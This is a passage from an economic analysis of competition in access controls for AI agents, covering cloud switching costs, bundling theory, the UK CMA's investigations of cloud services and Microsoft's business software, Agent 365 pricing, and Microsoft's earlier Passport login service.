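Neither study shows that fixed costs caused the concentration. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) takes the first study as a sign that larger suppliers could better absorb the cost of compliance, but Johnson and colleagues didn't measure suppliers' costs. They suggest that websites may have preferred large suppliers for their quality or because they seemed legally safer. In 2018 Google and Facebook stayed out of the industry's shared system for passing on visitors' consent. Websites mostly kept them anyway, even though this made them more work to use. That fits an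 explanation based on trust in big names better than one based on F/n. An entrant in agent controls could likewise cut its F to $200,000 and still lose a sale because the buyer trusts a larger company more.

Other markets responded differently. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found no large effect on how tracking companies were spread across Android apps in the UK, and some small specialists held fairly high shares. Among websites, the harm to small players lasted longer. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) covers 6,387 websites and reports that weekly visits were down 4.9% after three months and 10% after 18 months, with the losses concentrated among the smallest sites. *The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior* (2021) also found that the rise in concentration among websites had weakened but not disappeared after a year and a half.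 So a compliance rule may do more lasting damage to the small firms that have to follow it than to the small firms that supply them.

A website could reduce its legal risk under the GDPR by dropping suppliers, but a firm that wants to control its agents has to buy or build something extra. The closer comparison may therefore be with the tools that websites bought to comply. Johnson and colleagues found that use of privacy-compliance suppliers more than doubled by the end of 2018, from a very low base, and that this small market became 56.5% more concentrated. Yet TrustArc, the previous market leader, lost all of the few head-to-head contests with rivals in their sample.

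*Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) covers a longer period for one part of that market, the tools that ask website visitors for consent. Fewer than 20 suppliers were active before the GDPR, and one of them, Iubenda, served over 40% of the websites that used such a tool. Cookiebot and OneTrust then quickly took much of its share. In December 2023, OneTrust led among the world's million most popular websites with 27.6%. Cookiebot had 7.3% there and 14.7% in the countries under the GDPR. The new legal duty produced a market with a few large suppliers, but they weren't the old leaders. Agent controls may be harder for newcomers, because identity companies already hold the accounts of their customers' employees, which Iubenda never did.

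### Buying the controls instead of building them

Many companies need agent controls but don't want to sell them. A small software company that sells the expense agent, for example, can rent a login service, add an open-source policy engine such as OpenFGA, and have an AI model write much of the code that connects them. Progent and the gateway that Ali and colleagues tested suggest that the checking software can be small and cheap to run.

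AI-written code lowers costs for both the incumbent and the entrant, but the entrant saves more per user. If the fixed cost F halves from $5 million for both, the incumbent saves $0.25 per user and the entrant saves $50. The entrant still pays 200 times as much per user, but the difference falls from $99.50 to $49.75, and a customer comparing two prices cares about the difference. AI saves less on the parts of F other than writing code, because an auditor still has to examine the code and someone still has to be on call at night.

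When the small company rents its controls, the seller takes on the fixed cost and gains some of the advantage. How much it gains depends on the company's alternatives. If the company's only alternative is to build everything for $100 per user, an incumbent whose own cost is $0.50 can charge almost $100. With 50,000 users, its margin is nearly $5 million a year. If the company could put together adequate controls for $4 per user, the incumbent can charge only about that much plus something for convenience, and its margin falls to roughly $175,000. Open-source components can therefore hold down the price even for companies that never install them, as long as the seller believes they might.

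Competition between sellers would also limit the price, and some sellers may be specialists, as with the consent tools. But Okta and the large clouds also rent out login services, so a newcomer that rents one to lower its fixed cost, F, may still pay part of its revenue to an incumbent. For access controls alone, fixed costs seem to be a serious obstacle for very small suppliers but only a weak reason to expect the three largest clouds to beat the established specialists.

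The $4 limit on the price also applies only while the small company is free to choose a seller. Once a seller's product contains all the company's access policies and old logs, the seller can charge more, until leaving would cost the company less than staying.

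## Moving permissions and logs from one cloud to another

*Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), a survey of research by the economists Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer, explains how switching costs affect competition. Suppliers know they can charge settled customers more, so they compete hardest for customers who haven't chosen a supplier yet, often with introductory discounts.

Let S be the cost of switching and T the number of years over which the customer expects to benefit from it. Between two equally good products, the customer stays as long as:

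```
extra price per year  <  S / T
```

Suppose the example firm wants to move its 300 agents to another supplier's controls. Each agent has 10 access rules, an engineer needs two hours to rewrite and test a rule, and an hour of the engineer's time costs $100:

```
300 agents × 10 rules × 2 hours × $100 = $600,000
```

The work would take 750 eight-hour days, within the 300 to 900 days that the lower estimate in Baron's survey implied for first setting up the agents' credentials. Spread over three years, it would cost $200,000 a year. At the earlier assumed price of $60 per user, the firm pays $120,000 a year for its controls, so its supplier could raise that to almost $320,000 before the firm gained by leaving. If the supplier kept its price at $120,000, a rival couldn't win the firm even by giving its product away for three years, because the firm would save $360,000 but spend $600,000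 on the move.

If AI translation made the work ten times faster, moving would cost $60,000, or $20,000 a year over three years. A rival could then win the firm's business by charging a little under $100,000.

These are upper limits, because a supplier rarely knows exactly what leaving would cost a customer, and large customers bargain. Suppliers also compete for new customers, so one that expects to earn an extra $600,000 from the firm later may offer up to that much in discounts now, and the firm may end up paying no more overall. Farrell and Klemperer accept that this sometimes happens, but think that lock-in more often weakens competition and strengthens incumbents.

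They also describe how a supplier that must charge everyone the same price may prefer to keep it high for existing customers and let newcomers win the new ones. Most firms haven't yet given their agents their own identities, so many customers for agent controls are still new.

### How often customers change clouds

The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2023) ran from October 2023 to July 2025, following a referral from the communications regulator Ofcom. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation summary of final decision* (2025) gives market shares for the UK and the European Economic Area. In 2024, Microsoft and AWS each had 30–40% of the market for basic computing, storage and networking, while Google had 5–10%. In ready-made services for building and running applications, Microsoft had 20–30%, AWS 10–20% and Google 5–10%.

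Fewer than 1% of customers change cloud provider in a year. More customers use several clouds at once, as the example firm does, but this is uncommon among small and medium-sized ones. Large customers that do usually still spend most of their cloud budget with one provider.

Satisfied customers stay with their provider too, so a low switching rate doesn't prove that customers are stuck. Microsoft (2024) made this objection during the investigation and asked how much switching the CMA would expect in a competitive market. The CMA expected more than there is now, but its summary contains no target. It also found that Microsoft and AWS had earned returns substantially above their cost of capital for several years, which would be surprising if their customers could leave easily. But part of those returns may come from the expense of building data centers, which keeps rivals out even if customers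 can move easily.

Microsoft also argued that customers seldom move everything at once and more often choose a different provider for their next application. The example firm could likewise leave its 300 agents where they are and set up the 301st elsewhere. It would avoid the $600,000 but have two sets of rules to maintain. This works only if the new agent doesn't need the ledger, which AWS would still control.

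### Logins move more easily than access rules

Identity and access management (IAM) is the cloud industry's term for authentication and authorization together. The CMA's *Technical barriers working paper* (2024) contains separate findings on each.

Authentication carries over fairly well. Most clouds and identity providers support SAML and OIDC, two standards that let one service accept a login from another, and many support SCIM for managing accounts. AWS told the CMA that it had tested SCIM connections with seven outside products, which the CMA understood to include Okta, Ping Identity and Entra ID. Some customers had connected logins across several clouds without much trouble, but one found it complex to connect Okta to several clouds because its own engineers had to do most of the work and repeat it for every new application.

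Access rules are harder to move. The CMA's emerging view was that customers faced significantly higher costs when they had to rewrite these rules for another cloud or keep them matched across two. One customer said that cloud providers were tying their ready-made services more closely to their own access systems, which made daily management simpler but made it harder to leave. Another said that writing the rules takes deep knowledge of one cloud, and that this knowledge is of little use on another. IBM gave the example of conditions based on the time of day or the user's network location, which providers define differently.

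The rule that lets Maria's agent create an expense entry only when it is acting for a current employee may not transfer directly to another cloud. In the CMA's *Cloud infrastructure services provisional decision report* (2025), Oracle explained that a concept in one cloud may have no exact equivalent in another, and that one cloud may represent a single user as several. If the new cloud can't distinguish the agent from Maria, an engineer has to find another way to enforce the condition. Without that condition, the rule would appear to work but would let the agent file expenses for people who have left the company.

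Oracle also told the CMA that IAM services have no significant differences in features and that the major platforms all seem to support common standards. Both of its statements can be true, because two clouds may enforce the same rule but require engineers to write it differently.

Two large customers, the supermarket chain ASDA and the advertising group WPP, suggested that IAM might not be an obstacle for them, because they expected to be able to keep their existing IAM service when moving applications to another cloud. That is plausible for logins, but less so for the rules a cloud applies to its own resources. Okta would benefit if customers could do without the clouds' own IAM services, but it told the CMA that customers can't replace those services completely.

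AWS argued that technical differences are inherent in IT services and that regulation can't remove them. Microsoft thought that forcing clouds to become alike would also remove customers' reason to switch, which is to get something better. Microsoft's argument is stronger for databases than for access rules. A customer may well choose a cloud for its faster database, but probably not for the syntax of its access rules. Still, a cloud that can enforce more specific conditions on access does offer something useful, and a common standard might omit those conditions.

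The CMA's evidence came mostly from interviews and written answers. Microsoft pointed out that most participants in the customer research the CMA commissioned were discussing hypothetical moves. Customers and several cloud providers agree that access rules are harder to move than logins, so that finding seems fairly reliable. But the CMA didn't publish an estimate of the hours involved, and the example's figure of two hours per rule could easily be several times too high or too low.

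### Complaints about Active Directory and Entra ID

Microsoft customers may also find it difficult to move the accounts themselves. Many companies still keep employee accounts in Active Directory, Microsoft's older software for on-site computers, and connect it to Entra ID in the cloud.

A cloud provider told the CMA that Microsoft's Entra ID didn't accept accounts from other identity services through SCIM. A firm that wanted to keep its main directory at Okta would therefore need a custom connection to Microsoft. Another provider said that new users were automatically copied from Entra ID to its service but not the other way, so Entra ID often remained the customer's main directory. A software company said that customers whose main directory was elsewhere lost some features, including Conditional Access, which sets conditions for logging in.

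Google complained that Microsoft had placed artificial technical restrictions on Active Directory. Google said Entra ID lacks some of Active Directory's functions, so customers with older Microsoft software need both. Another provider said Microsoft had built connections between the two products that outsiders couldn't use.

Microsoft replied that customers with another company's identity service get much the same access to its cloud as those with Entra ID. It also said that nothing in Entra ID forces copying to run in one direction, and that the integration in question reflected what customers needed. In its earlier response, Microsoft had argued that a cloud provider can't make it easy for customers to move in while keeping it hard to move out. If the complaints about one-way copying are accurate, they are some evidence against that argument, because they describe a connection that works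 well only for firms that rely mainly on Microsoft.

Most of these complaints come from Microsoft's competitors, and customers' views were more varied. One customer told the CMA that it leaned towards Entra ID partly because it already used Active Directory and partly because Entra ID supported the most secure way of logging in without a password. That customer didn't feel forced to use Microsoft for computing or storage. Another said that the connections between Microsoft's products made leaving Office 365 and Entra ID unviable. For the example firm, Entra ID may therefore be hard to leave even if Microsoft's cloud computing is not.

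### Keeping old logs readable

The CMA also examined the tools engineers use to collect and analyze logs and other measurements from their systems. OpenTelemetry, a set of open specifications and free software, gives these records a common format. AWS, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM all offer tools that support it, and some customers told the CMA they prefer such tools.

The CMA concluded that OpenTelemetry may make different clouds' tools work together better, but not in every case. One customer had changed its monitoring supplier several times, with some technical difficulty each time. It said that standards exist for basic data collection, but that more advanced tools remain fragmented. Another customer called tooling and telemetry its biggest barrier to switching, because they are usually tied to one cloud.

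These findings mainly concern records that show whether a system is running properly. An audit log must also serve as evidence, so the firm should copy old entries unchanged instead of converting them. Copying them is cheap. If each of the 300 agents produces 1,000 one-kilobyte entries a day, a year of logs comes to about 110 gigabytes, which would fit on a laptop.

Making sense of the log entries later takes more work. An old entry may identify the expense agent only by its account number in Entra ID. If the firm closes that account, it needs its own record of which agent had which number, who was responsible for it and what it was allowed to do when the entry was made. Engineers also have to rewrite the security team's searches and alarms from the old supplier's query language, much as they rewrite access rules. Work on a common query language was under way in 2024, according to the CMA.

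The firm could instead keep paying the old supplier to store the logs until it no longer needs them. For a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, that means at least six months. The firm would be paying two suppliers during that time, but it wouldn't have to convert anything.

### Why agents could raise or lower the cost

Least privilege makes leaving a cloud more expensive because it requires more rules. If the example firm gave each agent one broad permission, it would have 300 rules, and moving them would cost $60,000. With ten narrow rules per agent, the cost would be $600,000, and with thirty it would be $1.8 million. The narrower rules make the firm safer but also more dependent on its supplier, even if the supplier does nothing to trap it. This may be the most direct way safe deployment favors incumbents, although it would equally protect a newcomer that won the firm's business first.

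Each new agent also adds an identity, in companies where programs already have far more accounts than people do. Narrow rules refer to more specific items, such as a mailbox, a table in the ledger or a job title in the employee directory. Each item may have a different name on another cloud, or may not exist there.

But many rules are duplicates. If the firm's 300 agents are of only 20 kinds, and agents of each kind share 10 rules, engineers have to rewrite 200 rules instead of 3,000. At two hours per rule, that costs $40,000 even without AI. The number of kinds therefore matters more than the number of agents, and 300 identical expense agents would be fairly easy to move. Some agents may have hardly any permanent rules. For example, Progent generates rules from each user's request, so a firm that used it would have to move the software but few stored rules.

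AI could reduce the cost further. A language model can draft a rule for another cloud in seconds, but someone has to check that it permits and forbids the same things as the old one. A rule that is too strict is easy to notice because an agent fails at its task and someone complains, but with one that is too loose, everything appears to work until an attacker uses the extra access or an agent uses it by mistake.

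Suppose writing a rule takes half an hour of the two hours and checking it takes the rest. If AI does the writing at no cost but engineers check as carefully as before, moving still costs $450,000. Cutting the cost tenfold would require software to do most of the checking too.

| Assumption | Cost of moving | Per year over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 different rules, no AI | $600,000 | $200,000 |
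| AI writes the rules, engineers check them all | $450,000 | $150,000 |
| AI makes writing and checking ten times faster | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| 200 shared rules, no AI | $40,000 | about $13,000 |

One way to automate the checking is to run last month's logged requests through both sets of rules and compare the decisions. This would catch most rules that are too strict but miss many that are too loose, because an ordinary month contains few of the requests the rules are meant to stop. A logic program like the one in Progent, which determines whether a change widens an agent's permissions, could cover cases that never appear in the logs, but to compare two clouds it would need an exact description of how each one interprets its rules.

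A common language for access rules would leave the firm with less to translate. AWS has developed Cedar, an open-source policy language for detailed permissions, and a software company told the CMA that Cedar might make up for the lack of standards in this area. If other clouds adopted it, the firm could keep the structure of its rules, and engineers would mainly have to replace the names of accounts and resources. But Okta pointed out that XACML, an earlier attempt at a common policy language, hadn't solved the problem. Rival clouds may also hesitate to build on a language that came from AWS, even though they can use it freely.

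The firm could also keep its rules in an independent gateway like the one Ali and colleagues tested. It could then change clouds by reconnecting the gateway, at least for the rules the gateway enforces. But it would depend on the gateway's supplier instead, and leaving that supplier would also have a cost.

Amazon's *Delivering good outcomes for UK customers* describes new features that simplify setting up access policies on AWS, and Microsoft says it is using AI to help customers manage and move their applications. Easier setup should help a firm moving to AWS. It may do little for a firm that is leaving, and it could even make leaving harder if customers respond by writing more rules.

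### The final decision and the new call for evidence

The CMA discussed IAM separately in its provisional decision of January 2025 because it came up so often in the evidence. It considered that differences in IAM and other supporting tools make it harder for customers to switch or combine clouds, though not equally for all customers.

In its final decision of July 2025, the CMA still counted technical barriers and the fees that clouds charge for transferring data out among the features that harm competition. It concluded that these barriers lock customers into their first choice of provider. In its summary, the CMA attributes the technical barriers to differences in features and interfaces, delays between clouds, skills that don't transfer and poor information from providers. The summary has no separate finding on access rules or logs. The CMA also found that AI had not yet materially changed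 competition in cloud services, so its evidence largely describes a market with few agents.

AWS and Microsoft announced changes in March 2026 to make it easier for UK customers to choose between clouds. In October the CMA said further steps were possible (*Business software and cloud services*, 2026). On 19 November 2026 it opened a call for evidence on how cloud developers use IAM and Kubernetes, an open-source system for running applications on different clouds. The call for evidence is separate from the CMA's case on Microsoft's business software.

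According to EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026), the questionnaire also covered how easily developers can switch between clouds, and the CMA particularly wanted answers from people with technical experience. The questionnaire closed on 3 December. Engineers who have moved a large set of access rules could tell the CMA how long each rule took and how much of that time they spent checking it.

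## Selling agent controls together with office software and cloud

Independent suppliers should find it easier to win firms that haven't yet chosen their agent controls, because those firms have no existing rules to rewrite. But such a firm may already buy office software or cloud computing from a large company, which can add its own agent controls to the package.

Suppose an independent supplier's control is worth $12 per user per month to the example firm and costs $5 to provide, while Microsoft's built-in control is worth $8 and costs $3. If each supplier charges only its cost, the firm gains $7 from the independent control and $5 from Microsoft's, so it buys the independent one.

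Now suppose Microsoft includes its control in the office suite at no separate price. The firm has $8 worth of control whatever it does, and the independent product would add only $4 of value for $5. So the firm stays with the built-in control:

```
priced separately:  12 - 5  >  8 - 3    independent wins
built in:           12 - 5  <  8        independent loses
```

Bundling gives the built-in control an advantage equal to the separate price the firm no longer pays, here $3. The firm would now choose the independent control only if it were worth more than $13, instead of more than $10. The firm may still pay for the built-in control through the price of the suite, but it pays that price whether or not it uses the control, so the price doesn't affect its choice between the two controls.

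Some firms would otherwise have bought nothing, and for them a control worth $8 at no extra charge is a clear improvement.

### When giving a control away pays

Economists at the University of Chicago argued from the 1950s on that a monopolist can't profit twice from one monopoly. Suppose the example firm values the office suite at $60 per user a month and has no good alternative to it. The firm could use the independent control on its AWS ledger even without the suite. For simplicity, assume that one more copy of the suite costs Microsoft nothing.

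If Microsoft sells the suite alone, it can charge $60, and the firm gains $7 from the independent control. If Microsoft sells the suite only with its own control, the package is worth $68 to the firm. The firm could still gain $7 by buying only the independent control, so it will pay at most $61 for the package. After the $3 cost of its control, Microsoft keeps $58, which is $2 less than it keeps by selling the suite alone.

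Microsoft can already profit from its monopoly through the price of its office suite, so pushing a worse agent control on customers only loses it money. On this view, a company that bundles its control anyway probably does so because customers like the package or because the package is cheaper to supply.

Michael Whinston (1990), in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion*, showed that the objection can fail when the rival has fixed costs. The rival needs a minimum number of customers to cover them, and bundling can leave it with too few, so it closes or never enters. In the example, Microsoft could then charge the full $68 and keep $65. A year of bundling would have cost it $24 per user, which the extra $5 a month would recover in about five months.

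Bundling can drive out a rival only if the rival believes Microsoft will keep doing it. Otherwise, the rival could borrow money and wait. Building the agent controls deep into the office suite makes the bundle hard to undo, so the rival is more likely to believe it will last. The rival also has to stay away after Microsoft raises the price. A new specialist could soon appear if it can use ready-made components, because it would need few customers to cover its costs, but one that had to build everything might not take the risk.

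Whinston also found that a monopolist usually benefits from good add-ons from rivals if customers can use them only with its main product, because the add-ons make that product more valuable. Agent controls don't fit that case well, since the example firm also wants them for its ledger at AWS.

A supplier may also bundle to protect its main product. *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power in Evolving Industries* (Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman, 2002) describes how a monopolist can hold back the maker of an add-on so that it can't compete in the main product's market later. An independent gateway that held all the firm's access rules might make Microsoft 365 easier to replace, even though the gateway isn't a substitute for it. Losing $2 per user could be a cheap way for Microsoft to prevent that.

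Bundling can also hurt a rival that stays in business. In *Bundling as an Entry Barrier* (2004), Barry Nalebuff considered a company with market power in two products and a rival that offers only one of them. Suppose the most customers would pay for each product is spread evenly between $0 and $100, the amount a customer would pay for one is unrelated to the amount they would pay for the other, and the company charges $50 for each. A rival with an equally good version of the second product can charge just under $50 and sell to half the customers. Ignoring costs, it earns about $25 per customer in the market.

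If the incumbent sells the two products only as a $100 package, a customer who buys from the rival has to give up the first product. At a price of p (in hundreds of dollars), the rival wins only customers who value its product above p and the first product below 1 − p:

```
rival's revenue per customer in the market = p × (1 - p)²
```

The rival's best price is then about $33, and the rival earns about $15 for each customer in the market instead of $25, even though the incumbent hasn't offered a discount. The rival loses most of the people who badly want the first product. In offices, that product might be email and documents, which nearly everyone wants.

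In *Platform Envelopment* (2011), Thomas Eisenmann, Geoffrey Parker and Marshall Van Alstyne described how a platform can enter a neighboring market by adding that market's functions to its own bundle. One example is Microsoft adding a media player to Windows, which hurt the streaming company RealNetworks. They expected this to work best when the two products share many users and components. Agent controls meet both conditions, because the same administrators would manage agents and employees, often with the same directory and logs.

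Shared components can also make the package better. If Microsoft's control saves the example firm's engineers $3 of setup work per user, it is worth $11 instead of $8. It would then beat the independent control by $8 to $7 even if the products were priced separately. So if the firm chooses the built-in control, that doesn't prove bundling was the reason.

### Agent 365 and the example firm's bill

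Microsoft Agent 365 is the main current example. According to Microsoft's *Choose an ecosystem partner for agent security and governance*, administrators can use it to monitor agents, manage their access and secure them. When it went on general sale on 1 May 2026, it covered agents that act for an employee and agents that work in the background with their own credentials. Support for agents that take part in a team's work was still in preview.

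Much of Agent 365 works through products that Microsoft already sells. Entra's network controls can limit which websites an agent reaches. Defender, which detects threats, and Intune, which manages employees' devices, can find agents that staff have installed on Windows computers without permission, starting with the popular agent OpenClaw. Microsoft also planned a June preview that would show which identities an agent has and which cloud resources those identities can reach. An independent supplier would probably have to persuade a customer to install more software before it could find the same unauthorized agents.

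Microsoft charges $15 per user a month for Agent 365 alone, or includes it in Microsoft 365 E7, a larger package that costs $99. Each license covers a person who manages or sponsors agents or uses them for work, so the bill depends on the number of people and not on the number of agents. For the example firm, it would be:

| Purchase | People covered | Cost per year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent 365 for employees who work with agents | 400 | $72,000 |
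| Agent 365 for everyone | 2,000 | $360,000 |
| Microsoft 365 E7 for everyone | 2,000 | $2,376,000 |

The figure of 400 people is an assumption. Agent 365 costs $180 a year per person, three times the $60 assumed in the earlier examples. A firm without Intune, Defender or Entra's paid features might have to pay more, and would need to check which functions the license includes.

Per-person pricing works much like bundling. An employee the firm has already licensed can sponsor another agent at no extra license cost. A rival that wants to sell controls for only the firm's 301st agent therefore competes with a price of zero, even if the firm never bought E7.

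The cost of Agent 365 for the whole firm depends on what else the firm buys from Microsoft. Suppose the firm already spends $90 per user a month on products that E7 includes. Moving everyone to E7 would add $9 per user a month, or $216,000 a year, which is less than the $360,000 for Agent 365 alone. Moving to E7 is cheaper than adding Agent 365 for any firm that already pays more than $84 per user a month for those products, because E7 costs $99 and Agent 365 costs $15.

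As in the worked example, a firm that has E7 would pay an independent supplier on top of a control it already owns. A firm without E7 can compare the independent's price with the $15 Microsoft charges for Agent 365 separately. An independent whose control costs $5 to run could charge $10 and still be much cheaper, so Microsoft's separate price now leaves room for competitors. That would change if Microsoft moved Agent 365 into cheaper packages that more firms already buy.

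### Controls that work best in the seller's own cloud

Agent 365 can also find agents that run on AWS and Google Cloud and add them to the firm's inventory. This feature was in preview in May, when Microsoft said administrators would soon be able to start, stop and delete those agents too. It helps firms find forgotten agents, but AWS still controls whether the invoice agent may change an entry in the ledger.

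The built-in control may therefore be worth much less on the ledger than on the firm's mail. If it is worth $3 there instead of $8, the independent control adds $9 of value for $5, and the firm buys it even if Agent 365 is free. That $3 may rise as Microsoft adds functions for other clouds, and above $7 the independent control would again add less than its $5 price.

AWS and Google package their agent controls with the platforms that run the agents. AWS includes AgentCore Identity in AgentCore, its set of services for building and running agents, though it can also work with outside identity providers. At launch, AWS charged for AgentCore Identity based on use, with no separate charge for agents on AgentCore's own runtime. Google provides Agent Identity for agents on its own agent platform and connects it to Google Cloud's permission system.

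So at the example firm, Microsoft may have to compete on AWS with controls that have no separate price, just as an independent supplier may on Microsoft 365. Competition between the two packages could keep Microsoft's and AWS's prices down but leave the independent with less business on both platforms. The independent's best prospect is probably a firm that wants the same rules in both clouds and would otherwise have to write and maintain them twice.

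Other software companies can also make a package more attractive by making their agents work with it. Zendesk, Egnyte and several others have set up their agents so that Agent 365 can manage them, and Microsoft says the customer's security team doesn't have to do any integration work. An independent supplier could ask the same companies for similar connections, but it could offer them fewer customers in return.

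### The UK case on Microsoft's business software

The CMA opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software on 14 May 2026, two weeks after Agent 365 went on sale. It is deciding whether to give Microsoft strategic market status, a designation for companies with substantial and entrenched power in a digital activity. The investigation covers office suites, PC and server operating systems, databases and security software. The CMA's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026) includes authentication and authorization in security software, and lists Entra ID, Active Directory, Intune and Defender among Microsoft's products in this area.

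The CMA's *Investigation Notice* also includes the Microsoft 365 admin center in the office suite. Customers see and manage Agent 365 partly through that center, so the case may well cover at least some of Agent 365's functions.

Microsoft's Enterprise Mobility and Security suite had 20 to 30 million users in UK organizations in the 2025 financial year and brought in $1 billion to $1.5 billion there. Microsoft's office software also had 20 to 30 million users. Many organizations probably use both, and Eisenmann and colleagues thought this kind of overlap makes it easiest to enter a neighboring market.

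The security figures imply that Microsoft earned between $33 and $75 per user that year, much less than the $180 list price of Agent 365. The comparison is rough, because large customers get discounts and Microsoft chooses how much of a package's price to count as security revenue. Still, it suggests that Microsoft hopes to earn significant revenue from agent controls rather than give them away.

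On 16 October the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft. It found that Microsoft had a strong position in every activity it examined, and attributed this to barriers to switching (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*). These barriers include Microsoft's commercial practices and the advantages of integration between its products (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*). The CMA is concerned that customers may not buy an alternative when Microsoft's package already includes some of the same features, as happens with the $12 control in the example.

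The CMA also listed security software bundles among the issues it might act on, according to *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* (Salvador, 2026). But the dispute centers on the prices and terms Microsoft sets for customers who run its software on rival clouds (EconoTimes, *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision*, 2026). The case could therefore go against Microsoft for reasons that have little to do with identity.

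The CMA published responses to its proposal on 2 December and must decide by 13 February 2027, according to *Proposed decision* (2026). Designation would allow the CMA to consider rules for Microsoft's conduct. It wouldn't mean that Microsoft had broken the law, and it wouldn't by itself stop the bundling.

### Microsoft's defense and its critics' evidence

In its first response, in June, Microsoft (2026) argued that Okta, Ping Identity and other identity providers are strong competitors. It pointed out that Microsoft 365 is one of the main services people log in to through Okta, so customers can combine the two. It also cited Okta's finding that 48% of its customers use both Microsoft 365 and Google's office suite.

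That 48% can't show whether bundling keeps customers from choosing Okta, because every company in the sample had already chosen it. The sample leaves out any firm that preferred Okta but kept Entra ID because it came with the suite. Okta's success is good evidence that Microsoft hasn't driven out every rival, which Whinston's account says could happen. It is weaker evidence against the effect Nalebuff described, in which the rival survives but earns less.

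Microsoft also argued that suites help customers. A small business or public body may want one supplier for its email, logins and security, while others can use Okta, Slack and CrowdStrike with Microsoft 365. Agent 365 partly fits this argument, because customers can buy it separately. But a firm that has the E7 suite and prefers another supplier's agent controls gets no refund for Agent 365. To stop paying for it, the firm would have to move to a smaller package and might lose other products or discounts.

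A specialist can do well alongside a bundle if its product catches attacks that the built-in one misses, because customers then have a reason to pay for both. Microsoft says, for example, that its security products and those of Darktrace, a British security company, together block 25% more threats than either company's do alone. A supplier that adds something new therefore benefits more than one that does the same job somewhat better.

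Microsoft's other main argument is that AI increases competition. Small teams can now build sophisticated business tools, and assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude compete with Microsoft's Copilot. The company told the CMA that companies can't entrench their power in a market that changes this fast.

Cheaper software development helps newcomers, as the earlier fixed-cost example showed, but it doesn't remove the problem bundling creates. The independent supplier in the bundling example loses even though it already has the better product. Popular assistants from other companies don't necessarily weaken Microsoft's position in identity either. Microsoft plans for Agent 365 to find and manage Claude Code, a coding agent from its competitor Anthropic, so more competition between agents could bring Microsoft more customers for its controls.

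Microsoft's support for open ways of connecting agents, including the Model Context Protocol, is a more direct answer to the complaints. These let customers use other companies' agents with Microsoft's software, but they don't let another firm replace Microsoft's access controls. For example, Claude could read a document in Microsoft 365 through such a connection, but the connection wouldn't let an independent supplier decide whether Claude may read it.

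Most of the organizations that answered the CMA's first request for comments supported designating Microsoft as having strategic market status. Adshead (2026) counted 25 of these supporters in *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses*. Shaping Competition in the Digital Age, an academic research project, argued that Microsoft's products are connected technically as well as through a shared price list, because they use the same identity systems, Entra ID and Active Directory, and exchange data through a common interface.

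Microsoft could cancel a discount in a day but would need much longer to separate products that share an identity system. A rival therefore has more reason to expect the package to last, which matters for Whinston's argument. But the shared identity system also saves customers work, so it supports Microsoft's defense as well as its critics' case.

An anonymous provider of AI services (2026) that competes with Microsoft told the CMA that business customers use Microsoft's office, identity, security, administration and AI products together, and asked the CMA to assess them as one system. Microsoft rejected that approach because many organizations use different suppliers for different products. The approach matters for agent controls because Microsoft might look open to challenge in identity alone but much stronger when customers choose a whole package.

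Many critics have a commercial interest. The Open Cloud Coalition, which published *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft’s Business Software Ecosystem*, has 27 members, including smaller cloud providers that compete with Microsoft. CCIA, a technology trade association whose members also compete with Microsoft, supported examining the products together but warned the CMA to consider their complexity when designing rules. These competitors know the barriers well, but they also gain if the CMA restrains Microsoft.

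The critics' best-known figure is an estimate by the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, that Microsoft's licensing practices cost the UK public sector about £60 million a year. The Open Cloud Coalition cited the estimate, and EconoTimes noted that it isn't a CMA finding. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't measure the effect of bundling identity software, since it doesn't show how many organizations preferred another supplier's access controls but took Microsoft's because they were already in the package.

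The CMA has hired Jigsaw Research to ask UK customers how they choose business software, what alternatives they have and whether they could switch, according to the CMA's *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026). The interviews could include firms that made exactly this choice. The research is qualitative, so it would be better at explaining why they did so than at showing how common such firms are.

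Microsoft repeated its opposition in the second round of responses, arguing that the proposed scope was too broad and that success isn't evidence of entrenched power. Google supported designation and cited the European Commission's 2025 remedy for Microsoft Teams as a reason to act promptly. Microsoft had sold Teams, a communications product, with its office suites, so that remedy is a closer precedent for agent controls than the cloud licensing dispute is.

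The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also been examining Microsoft. ProPublica reported in 2024 that the FTC's antitrust inquiry covered the bundling of Office with security and cloud products, including Entra ID. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that the FTC had demanded information from Microsoft's competitors, with questions about how Microsoft includes AI, security and identity software in other products. These reports don't establish that the bundling harmed competition.

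## What happened with single sign-on

Microsoft has tried before to make other companies rely on its login. In 1998 it acquired a login service, Passport, from Firefly, and a year later it began licensing it to other websites, according to Directions on Microsoft (2007), an analyst firm. A Passport user could log in to all participating websites with one password. An add-on stored the user's address and card number and filled them in at checkout.

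Passport is a good test of whether control of login leads to control of markets, because Microsoft had nearly every advantage. Its software ran on more than 90% of desktop computers. Every Hotmail account was also a Passport account, and Microsoft tied Passport closely to Windows XP, as CBS News reported. According to the NZ Herald, Microsoft wanted Passport to give it a key position in online shopping. eBay joined in 2001. But by the end of 2004, Microsoft had stopped trying to sign up outside websites.

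### Why websites refused Passport

According to a press report reposted on The Mail Archive, large merchants didn't want Microsoft standing between them and their customers, and they feared the company might one day charge a fee on their sales.

Suppose an online shop gets 100,000 orders a year, each worth $50, and earns $5 on each. If Passport brings in 2% more orders, the shop gains $10,000 a year. But if half of all orders later come from customers who log in with Passport, a 1% fee on those orders would cost the shop about $25,000 a year. It could then drop Passport, but it might lose customers who had no other login there. A cautious shop might therefore turn Passport down even if joining were free.

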